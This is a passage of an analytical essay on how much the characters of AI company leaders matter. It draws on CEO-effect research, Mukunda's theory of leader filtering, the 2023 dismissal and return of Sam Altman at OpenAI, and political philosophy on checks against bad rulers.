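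Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to stand out, because growth in autocracies is more erratic. So autocrats, who probably matter most, are no easier to judge by results. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 is likewise weak evidence about Dario Amodei, because demand for AI was rising fast across the industry and the company's staff and earlier models also contributed.

### How much of a company's results is due to its chief executive

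Because managers move between companies, researchers can test their influence in a way they can't with the leaders of countries. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 executives who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies, using data on about 600 companies from 1969 to 1999. If a company takes on more debt after a manager arrives, and the manager's next company does the same, the manager probably influenced both increases.

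Once lasting differences between companies and changes in each company's circumstances were accounted for, adding the managers' identities explained, on average, just over four percentage points more of the variation in company policies. This is modest overall, but managers made more difference to some decisions, including acquisitions, dividends and cost-cutting, which a few people at the top can make themselves.

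Bertrand and Schoar offered two explanations. Managers might impose their own style on a company, or a board that already wants acquisitions might hire someone known for making them. In the second case, the manager carries out the change but did not originate it. The sample also leaves out people who have only ever run one company, such as Zuckerberg. Musk runs several at once, which would make a better comparison, but one person is too few to support a general conclusion.

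Researchers have argued for decades over how much chief executives affect profits. They usually use many years of data to calculate how much of the variation in profitability comes from the year, the industry and the company. They then attribute any remaining variation that coincides with a change of chief executive to the "CEO effect", which they have often estimated at around 15% of the total variation.

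Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that this method attributes the effects of luck to leadership. If a company's profits depended only on coin tosses, two chief executives who each served four years would almost certainly have different average results, and the method would attribute the difference to them. Fitza measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in real data, then replaced the profits with random numbers and still got 13.3%. He concluded that only about 4 to 5% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

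Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and found a CEO effect of 18.0% in real data and 11.0% in random data. The effect appears in random data because each average added to the calculation accounts for a little random variation. Their data had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. Once the calculation includes an average for each company, the chief executives add 2,228 more, which is 10.9% of the number of results. A standard correction for this reduced the CEO effect to 13.0% in the real data and to zero in the random data. A different statistical method, which treats chief executives as grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8% and 0.1%.

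In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) replied that his critics' random numbers were too simple. Real luck can last, as when a large contract raises profits for several years under one chief executive. With more realistic assumptions about luck, he argued, the CEO effect was "almost indistinguishable" from chance whatever the method. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) tested leaders in politics, business and sport. They found significant effects for political leaders, especially outside democracies, but little evidence that chief executives influence their companies' performance. In *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) judged Fitza's claim about chance to be unwarranted. In *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) used another method on a larger sample and generally confirmed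 a high estimate of the CEO effect.

Fitza was right that a good deal of the CEO effect in older estimates was luck. Quigley and Graffin's correction removes the simplest kind of luck but not lasting luck, so the true effect is probably well below 22% of the variation in company performance and may be small.

The dispute matters less for AI companies than it seems to. Both sides had to leave out companies that had only one chief executive throughout the period, because the data could not separate that person's effect from the company's. This excluded the companies most like AI companies still run by their founders. Both sides also measured return on assets, and a leader could have no effect on that for years and then make one disastrous decision about safety. Most of the chief executives they studied had risen through similar careers. When leaders are alike, replacing one with another changes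 little, so they will seem not to matter even if the job carries enormous power.

### Founders and Gautam Mukunda's theory of filtering

The political scientist Gautam Mukunda built a theory on that last point in *Indispensable* (2012). Most organisations filter their future leaders through promotions, at which superiors can turn away candidates who seem reckless, eccentric or incompetent. After twenty years, the remaining candidates are so alike that it hardly matters which one gets the job. An unfiltered leader reaches the top by a shorter route, such as luck, inheritance or a crisis. Nobody has had the chance to remove the unusual ones, so unfiltered leaders include both the best and the worst.

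Suppose that people's suitability for a job follows a bell curve, and that the filter removes everyone more than one standard deviation from the average. The remaining candidates vary about half as much as the original group. Without the filter, about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations worse than average, and the same proportion are that much better. Among five unfiltered leaders, there is about an 11% chance that at least one is that bad and the same chance that at least one is that good, whereas the filter rules out both.

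Mukunda tested the theory on American presidents by comparing their political experience with historians' rankings. Presidents who had spent little time in high office, such as Abraham Lincoln, tended to rank near the top or bottom, while those who had spent longer there ranked closer to the middle. However, there have been fewer than fifty presidents, and a country in crisis may be more willing to choose an outsider. Crises also give presidents the chance to succeed or fail on a large scale, so a filtered politician might also have ranked near the top or bottom if he had been president in 1861.

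The heads of the AI developers reached their positions by very different routes.

| Leader | Route to the top | Filtering by superiors |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Started Facebook as a student and has always run it | Almost none |
| Elon Musk | Founded or took over a series of companies | Almost none |
| Sam Altman | Founded a start-up, ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI | Some |
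| Dario Amodei | Worked as a researcher at Baidu and Google, led research at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic | Some |
| Sundar Pichai | Joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015 | Long |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Joined DeepMind in 2012 and rose through its research staff | Long |

The founders fit the theory quite well. No employer ever had to decide whether Zuckerberg was ready to run a large company. Amodei has remarked on the randomness of who ended up leading AI companies, and Mukunda would expect leaders to vary most under those conditions.

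Investors and markets do filter founders, but for qualities such as persuasiveness and determination. Most start-ups fail, and a founder has to persuade investors repeatedly. A founder who promises the impossible and believes it may raise more money than a cautious one, and investors who can lose only what they put in have good reason to gamble on unusual people. Someone who gets through ten rounds of fundraising has proved persuasive and determined, and perhaps lucky, but few of those investors will have asked how the founder would respond to evidence that the product was dangerous.

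Time can also partly serve as a filter. Zuckerberg has run his company for more than twenty years, so outsiders know far more about how he behaves than they did when he started. For Mukunda, however, a filter has to be able to remove people, and shareholders who learn that a founder takes alarming risks can't remove him if he holds most of the votes.

When Kavukcuoglu took over from Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, a filtered leader replaced a founder. Mukunda's theory predicts that Kavukcuoglu will make fewer surprising decisions, good or bad. This prediction would be hard to test, because Hassabis had also worked under Google's management for years and is still involved as chair.

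## What the dismissal and return of Sam Altman showed

Studies of executives and presidents describe averages, but in November 2023 OpenAI's directors had to judge one chief executive, Sam Altman, from the record of his conduct. They dismissed him on a Friday and then found out how hard it was to replace him. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had agreed to leave the board.

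### Five days in November

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six. Three of these worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders with no stake in the business: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. The outsiders would have a majority if Sutskever joined them.

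On Friday 17 November, around midday in California, the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of compute, had almost no warning.

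Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return, and the directors began to discuss it. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting those leaders in charge. Sutskever recalled under oath in October 2025 that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

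Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. By Monday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit there.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quoted the letter's claim that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

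The remaining three directors relented on Tuesday. D'Angelo kept his seat and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, which covered the later trial, described Nadella as instrumental in both Altman's return and the choice of the new directors. OpenAI told staff that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board.

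### Why legal power was not enough

Strictly speaking, the directors never lost their power. Altman clarified in court that they dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their own successors. California Insider reported that he had also said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him, but that this had not worked in practice. He called this "its own kind of governance failure".

The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but the company depended on engineers who could resign and on computers that belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If it had hired the staff as well, it could have continued much of the work without the nonprofit.

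Most employees had equity in OpenAI and would soon be able to sell some of it in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Suppose an employee's stake is worth $2 million if everyone stays, and loses value in proportion to the number of colleagues who leave. If a job elsewhere is worth $500,000 to her, she gains by leaving only if she expects more than 75% of her colleagues to go. If a rival offers her a job worth $1 million, the threshold falls to 50%. This invented example shows how a company can be stable as long as employees expect one another to stay, but lose its staff once that expectation changes. Microsoft's offer lowered the threshold, and the letter let every employee see how many others were ready to leave.

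The letter said that its signatories "may choose to resign", and nobody had to carry out the threat. Some people probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, and others because almost everyone around them had. The share who signed, 97%, shows how much of the staff's support the directors had lost, but not how many people would have left.

The directors had their own threat, to let the company fail. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent with the mission. The employees quoted the remark against her in their letter, and Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that she had said something of the kind, even more directly. Her position is defensible for a charity, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might do better to close than to build something dangerous. But after Nadella's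 offer, closing OpenAI would have sent most of its researchers to continue their work at Microsoft, which had no such mission.

The directors also told the staff very little, explaining the dismissal in a single sentence about candour. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He had kept his evidence from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them [the board's discussions] disappear". Secrecy allowed the directors to reach a vote, but it left them with no allies prepared for what came next. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

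In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas found it alarming that a company was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. By Bovens's definition of accountability, the directors had not held Altman accountable either, because they dismissed him without a hearing. No outside body had the authority to demand the directors' reasons. The employees demanded them instead, although they had money at stake.

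### The evidence about Altman's honesty

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, oversaw the review, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but no full report, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what the lawyers found.

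According to that summary, the cause was "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board, and the November announcement had stated the directors' reasons accurately. They had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive for reasons that do not oblige it to. The summary does not state whether Altman had lied. The new board expressed full confidence in him and restored his seat on the board.

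Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he "started lying to other board members" to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

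These examples differ in weight. Taylor and Summers answered the one about ChatGPT by pointing out that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Few people inside the company expected it to matter so much. OpenAI had said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he gained nothing from it. The claim about safety procedures is the most serious and the least documented, since Toner did not say which procedures she meant. It is also easier to reconcile with the WilmerHale summary than it first seems, because a director who thinks no product is dangerous today can still refuse to work with a chief executive whose safety reports she can't rely on.

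The dispute over her paper is less clear. Sutskever, who voted with her, testified that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and that he had at one point supported removing her or asking her to go. So Altman was not alone in wanting her off the board. Sutskever's testimony doesn't settle whether Altman misreported what other directors thought.

Sutskever wrote the most detailed case against Altman. When the outside directors asked him for evidence in autumn 2023, he sent them a 52-page memo in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman, that he had been considering this for at least a year, and that he had waited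 until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed that parts of the memo relied on second-hand claims Sutskever had not checked. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. One passage accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought of a safety board's role in approving GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Another passage said that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from a colleague, whom he never asked. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has said that it asked Altman to choose between two jobs and did not fire him. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he answered,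 "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

Sutskever said he wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. Murati supplied most of them, so they reveal more about her experience of Altman than about how he treated everyone else.

The same people testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he sought the removal of both men and $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, to be paid to the nonprofit. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

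Murati's recorded testimony gave some of the first-hand evidence that the memo had lacked. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her concern that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Toner described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). Altman called himself honest and trustworthy. According to ABC7 News, he said that there had been misunderstandings, that he was unaware of some of the accusations, and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

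Hardly any of these witnesses was neutral. Murati and Sutskever had both founded rival companies, and Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending their decision to dismiss Altman. But Sutskever also had financial reasons not to harm OpenAI. He still had a stake in the company that he put at about $7 billion, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He could have lost far more than he gained by damaging its chief executive, which makes his testimony more credible than it would be if he were only a rival.

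On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman had deceived his directors. Two senior executives and two outside directors have described similar conduct under oath. Their testimony is good evidence that people who worked closely with Altman stopped believing him. It is weaker evidence that he told any particular lie, because he disputes the interpretation and the public has seen only some of the documents.

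### What changed at OpenAI afterwards

Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart, joined the board in March 2024. Their experience of running or advising large organisations made them less likely to repeat the mistakes of November 2023. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried they lacked their predecessors' experience of AI safety. The board also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Summers left the board in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

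OpenAI broke up two safety teams in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike had led the superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Both left in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had a new idea that suited a new company. Later that month OpenAI set up a safety and security committee of the board with Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) said that his role could draw scrutiny given Leike's criticisms, and he left the committee in September. Towards the end of the year OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, and Campbell resigned.

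Altman's victory only partly explains this. Campbell testified that the company had been moving from research towards commercial products throughout her time there. Two directors who might have resisted left the board after the dismissal failed, but the success of ChatGPT had already given OpenAI customers and put it under pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

Equity also gave OpenAI leverage over its staff. In May 2024 it emerged that the company could cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, and the company dropped it. A year later, twelve former employees accused him in a court filing of lying about how much he had known.

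The last big change was to the legal structure that had made the dismissal possible. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take control of the business away from the nonprofit. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, and the public benefit corporation it created in October still answers to the nonprofit, at least formally. Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about the deal, and Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour. Assuming their version of the facts was correct, he said, the nonprofit had given up a great deal without properly valuing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

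### Two readings of the same facts

On one reading, the directors judged Altman's character correctly but were overpowered by stronger forces. The sworn testimony supports their judgment of his character, and so, to a degree, does WilmerHale's finding that they acted within their discretion. Altman's conduct during the crisis also roughly matched Sutskever's prediction, since he did find a way to make the decision disappear. However, any popular chief executive who thought his dismissal unjust would have called his friends and fought back, so this conduct doesn't show whether Altman was manipulative or had been wronged. The reading also doesn't account well for the directors' own errors. They relied on evidence they hadn't checked and did not hear Altman's side, so even if their conclusion was right, they had not done enough to show others that it was.

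A competing interpretation is that the directors failed to explain themselves, and that the staff's equity and the company's dependence on investors would have produced the same result whoever was in charge. These claims are in tension, because if financial interests were decisive, a better explanation would have made no difference.

The actions of Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence of whether an explanation would have helped. They knew the evidence against Altman better than anyone, since Murati had supplied it and Sutskever had written it down in a memo, yet by Monday both wanted him back. Sutskever said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. If even they preferred Altman to a collapse, the memo would hardly have persuaded seven hundred employees once the collapse seemed near. It would probably have had a better chance on Friday, before Microsoft had made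 an offer and while staff still expected one another to stay.

The phrase "whoever was in charge" is harder to defend. Investors and staff wanted OpenAI to keep its value, and another chief executive could in principle have reassured them. The board tried two that weekend. Employees even complained in their letter that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. But they demanded Altman and Brockman by name, and Nadella built his offer around the same two men. In the example with the invented figures, the money explains why a company can shift from one state to the other, but people also need a reason to expect a mass departure. Altman's employees had a reason because each could guess that the others would follow him. If a less admired chief executive had been dismissed,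 with the same shareholders and contracts, the dismissal might have lasted.

Neither reading fully fits the facts. Employees' equity and Microsoft's offer to hire them made a revolt possible, and Altman's standing with staff and investors made it happen. Because the directors stayed silent, they could not counter either. Whether they had judged Altman's honesty correctly had almost no effect on the result, because the people who decided it were not considering that question.

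### Toner and McCauley's conclusion

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who lost the dispute, argued in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024 that private companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments must start building effective rules, according to the summary in Best of AI's *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024). They stood by the dismissal and saw Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

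Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They rejected the former directors' account and cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). Their experience is weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors, because a chief executive under investigation has good reason to be open with the people who ordered it. The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests, because Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

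The episode fits Toner and McCauley's limited claim that self-governance is unreliable, since the safeguard failed the first time its holders used it against a determined chief executive. One case cannot prove that self-governance always fails, and a more experienced board might have avoided some of the mistakes made in this one. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, judged that the episode illustrated both the promise and the limits of nonprofit control. No shareholder could have stopped the board's vote to dismiss Altman, and the dismissal held for at least a weekend before he returned.

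Another article in Lawfare that October concluded that companies should persist with internal governance but do more to shield the people who oversee it from the profit motive. OpenAI had already done part of this, since its outside directors owned no equity. The pressure on them came from employees and a business partner who did have money at stake, and no rule about directors' shareholdings would have changed that.

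## The argument that structure matters more than individuals

After losing their seats on OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley concluded that governments must regulate AI companies because the companies cannot govern themselves. Their conclusion does not depend on whether Altman was honest. It follows an old tradition in political philosophy that people who design institutions should prepare for bad leaders instead of relying on good ones. If this tradition is right, the public should focus on the rules AI leaders work under rather than their characters.

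### Knaves, devils and bad rulers

David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) takes up political writers' maxim that whoever designs a constitution should assume every man is a knave who cares only for his private interest. The constitution must then make it in his interest to serve the public. Otherwise, citizens have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which Hume considered no protection at all.

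Hume found it strange that the maxim that everyone should be supposed a knave could be true in politics but "false in fact", and he gave two explanations. First, honour restrains most people when they act alone, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever helps the party, and they soon learn to ignore its opponents. Second, an assembly decides by majority. If 60 of its 100 members follow their private interest, the other 40 lose every vote, and the assembly acts as if it had no honest members. Both explanations apply to companies. For example, an engineer who would never endanger a neighbour may still help rush out a risky product if everyone in the office approves.

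Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume's essay. His ally James Madison described how to put it into practice in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American Constitution. Each branch of government should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have personal motives for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator doesn't have to love liberty to oppose a president who takes over the Senate's powers, because the senator would lose influence too.

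Madison's two conditions were that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and that they should not depend on another branch for their pay. He made an exception to the first for judges, because they serve for life and so soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He thought people used rival interests to make up for missing virtue in private affairs as well as public ones.

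Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him and secretly hopes to exempt himself from them. A devil who would like to steal still supports a police force, because without one the others would steal from him. A good constitution sets these selfish aims against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Kant had noticed a difficulty with this in a 1784 essay, which is that people need a master to make them obey the law, but the master is also a person and needs a master too.

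In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper criticised most political thinkers since Plato for asking who should rule and answering with the wise, the people or some other deserving group. He wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. He thought rulers had rarely been better than average and that it was reckless to build a political system on the hope of finding excellent ones. He valued democracy mainly because it lets citizens remove a government without bloodshed. Shareholders at Meta and SpaceX have no comparable way to remove the chief executive.

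### The argument applied to AI

Altman made this argument himself at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, when he said that no one person should be trusted with this technology and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. According to WNYC Studios' interview with the *New Yorker* reporters, Sutskever came to think that Altman was not the man who should have his finger on the button. Popper would have objected to giving anyone sole control, whatever their character.

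Technology journalist Karen Hao gives a longer structural account in *Empire of AI* (2025), which compares companies like OpenAI to colonial empires. In a *Scientific American* interview, *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said that these companies gather economic and political power by dispossessing most of the rest of the world, and that the quest for AGI is the ideology that justifies this. Deck (2025), who reviewed the book for *The Nation* in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, wrote that Hao attributes the industry's problems to its pursuit of scale. OpenAI's researchers worked out how predictably a model improves with more data, compute and parameters, and the company's leaders organised the business around that finding.

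Competitors then did the same. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Meta turned from virtual reality to AI. If Hao is right about the industry, a new chief executive at any of these companies would face investors who expect growth and rivals building bigger models.

Some of the harms she reports have little to do with whether a leader is honest. Deck describes Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan who worked for an OpenAI contractor. The contractor assigned him 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month so that OpenAI could train a filter. He earned less than $13 a day and became depressed. A truthful chief executive who wanted a cheap filter would have had the same reason to hire that contractor, though a more considerate one could easily have afforded to pay the workers more.

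Hao does not treat leaders as interchangeable. Her book is partly a character study of Altman, and according to Deck she presents scaling as his agenda as well as the company's. She told Scientific American that it is hard to know whether he believes the grand claims about AGI or finds them politically useful. She also denies that the industry's course is inevitable, and would prefer specialised models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed relatively few chips to train. Her account therefore gives good reason to doubt that a better chief executive would fix the industry, but less reason to ignore who the chief executive is.

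### Four premises

The structural argument about AI leaders has four premises:

1. Competition pushes anyone who leads an AI developer towards similar choices.
2. Nobody can reliably judge a leader's character in advance.
3. Power changes the people who hold it.
4. Leaders eventually leave, but the powers of the post remain.

If they are all true, effort that goes into rules should do more good than the same effort spent on choosing or examining leaders.

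Competition has the most influence over choices that a company's survival depends on. A developer that stopped training better models while its rivals continued would soon lose its customers, so all of them keep training. But a fast-growing company can afford some expensive choices. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026. It could have turned away a tenth of that business and still grown more than sixfold. Competition also hasn't made developers identical. Meta published the weights of its leading models for years while OpenAI kept most of its own secret, although both wanted to attract the same programmers.

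Selecting leaders for their character is less useful because character is hard to judge, but it can still considerably reduce the risk of abuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates would abuse their power, and that a board judges 70% of each group, dangerous and safe, correctly. It would approve 56 of the 80 safe candidates and 6 of the 20 dangerous ones. About 10% of those it approved would be dangerous, half the original share. But this board can reject any candidate, whereas no board could reject a founder like Mark Zuckerberg.

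The Swiss experiment with student leaders gives some support to the claim that power changes people. But the claim is a weak argument for ignoring leaders, because it is a reason to keep watching them after they take the job.

How much leadership turnover matters depends on the company. Google can change the head of its AI division in a day, but Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004 and may do so for another thirty years. In the long run, even founders leave. The power of Anthropic's Class F share, for example, could end up with only three of the seven founders. Leaders can also drop their promises while still in office. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, and dropped the pledge in 2025 under the same chief executive.

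### A model with five successive leaders

Simple arithmetic helps compare better leaders with better checks. If five people lead a company in succession, and each has a 20% chance of seriously abusing the position, the formula for the unilateralist's curse puts the chance of at least one abuse at 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, or 67%, if nothing stops them. The company could halve the risk from each leader by selecting them more carefully, or it could set up a check that stops 90% of attempted abuses.

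| Arrangement | Risk from each leader | Chance of at least one abuse |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20% | 67% |
| Better selection | 10% | 41% |
| A check that stops 90% of abuses | 2% | 10% |
| The same check, if half of would-be abusers can disable it | 11% | 44% |
| Better selection and a check nobody can disable | 1% | 5% |
| Better selection and a check that half can disable | 5.5% | 25% |

The 11% combines two groups. Half of the would-be abusers, or 10% of all leaders, disable the check and abuse their power. The other half face the check, which misses one in ten of them and so adds 1%.

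All the inputs are invented, and the check outperforms selection partly because the model assumes it is so effective. A check that stopped only half of abuses would do just as well as selection that halved the risk. The model also assumes that the leaders' chances are independent, that each has one opportunity, that every abuse is equally bad, and that the check never blocks a good decision. Independence is doubtful if leaders choose successors who resemble themselves. In the extreme case, where all five are alike, the chance of at least one abuse without a check falls to 20%, but if the first leader is an abuser, the other four are too.

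If a leader who disables the check leaves it disabled for all later leaders, the chance of at least one abuse remains 44%, because that leader has already committed one, but the expected number of abuses over the five terms rises from 0.55 to about 0.63.

The benefit of selecting leaders more carefully depends heavily on how many would-be abusers can disable the check. If none can, better selection lowers the risk by five percentage points, from 10% to 5%. If half can, it lowers the risk by 19 points, from 44% to 25%. Once more than four in nine can disable the check, the company would do better to have no check and select its leaders carefully. The leaders most willing to abuse their power may also be the most skilful at getting round a check, in which case an estimate based on the average leader would be too optimistic.

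Madison's condition about appointments is meant to stop people from controlling the bodies that restrain them. Meta and SpaceX plainly fail it, since their chief executives can elect the directors who supervise them. OpenAI fails it in part, because the foundation's board and the company's share many members. Anthropic does better, since its trustees choose their own successors and the founders' votes cannot remove them. But Madison also distrusted any "self-appointed authority" that was independent of society, because it might side with the wrong party and the public could not correct it.

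Formal independence may still not be enough. At OpenAI in 2023, Altman didn't have the votes to overrule the directors who dismissed him, but the staff and Microsoft overruled them in practice. Hume observed that the House of Commons had the legal power to take everything from the king, because it controlled his money. He explained that it held back because the crown could offer its members well-paid offices, so most of them would have lost by such a takeover. In both cases, a body with full legal power could use it only as far as private interests allowed. Anyone who designs a check for an AI company therefore has to consider the employees' shares and the cloud contracts as well as the charter.

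### People write the rules

One objection is that individuals create the structures. Anthropic's founders created the trust that can now replace most of the company's board, although no law or competitor forced them to. Under Musk, xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. Both companies faced the same market, so the difference between their structures probably reflects what their founders wanted. If so, a founder's character may matter most before the rules are written, and it continues to have an effect through those rules after the founder leaves.

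Supporters of the structural argument could reply that this is a reason to let legislatures write the rules. But legislators are people too, and so are the officials who apply the laws they pass. Popper accepted this, comparing institutions to fortresses, which must be both well designed and properly manned. Hamilton used Hume's maxim, but he also wrote in *Federalist 76* that supposing everyone to be corrupt was nearly as great an error as supposing everyone to be upright, because delegating power requires relying on some people's honour.

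The objection is right that individuals create structures, but that doesn't make structures less important. An honest founder who creates a strong outside check protects the public in case the founder later becomes less trustworthy. Anyone who admires a leader should therefore want that leader to accept such a check while still willing to do so.

### How much discretion leaders have

In 1987 the management researchers Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to settle a similar dispute about ordinary companies. Some scholars believed that a company's environment decides its fate and that managers change little. Others believed that managers shape the results by choosing the company's strategy. Hambrick and Finkelstein argued that it depends on how much discretion managers have. Managers have more discretion in industries that are growing fast, sell varied products and face few regulations.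 They have less in organisations with a heavy investment in plant or a strong board. Discretion also depends on the manager, because some people notice options that others miss.

They tested the idea in 1990 on 100 companies in the computer, chemical and natural gas industries. The longer a company's top managers had been in place, the more closely the company kept to its existing strategy. This link was strongest where managers had the most discretion.

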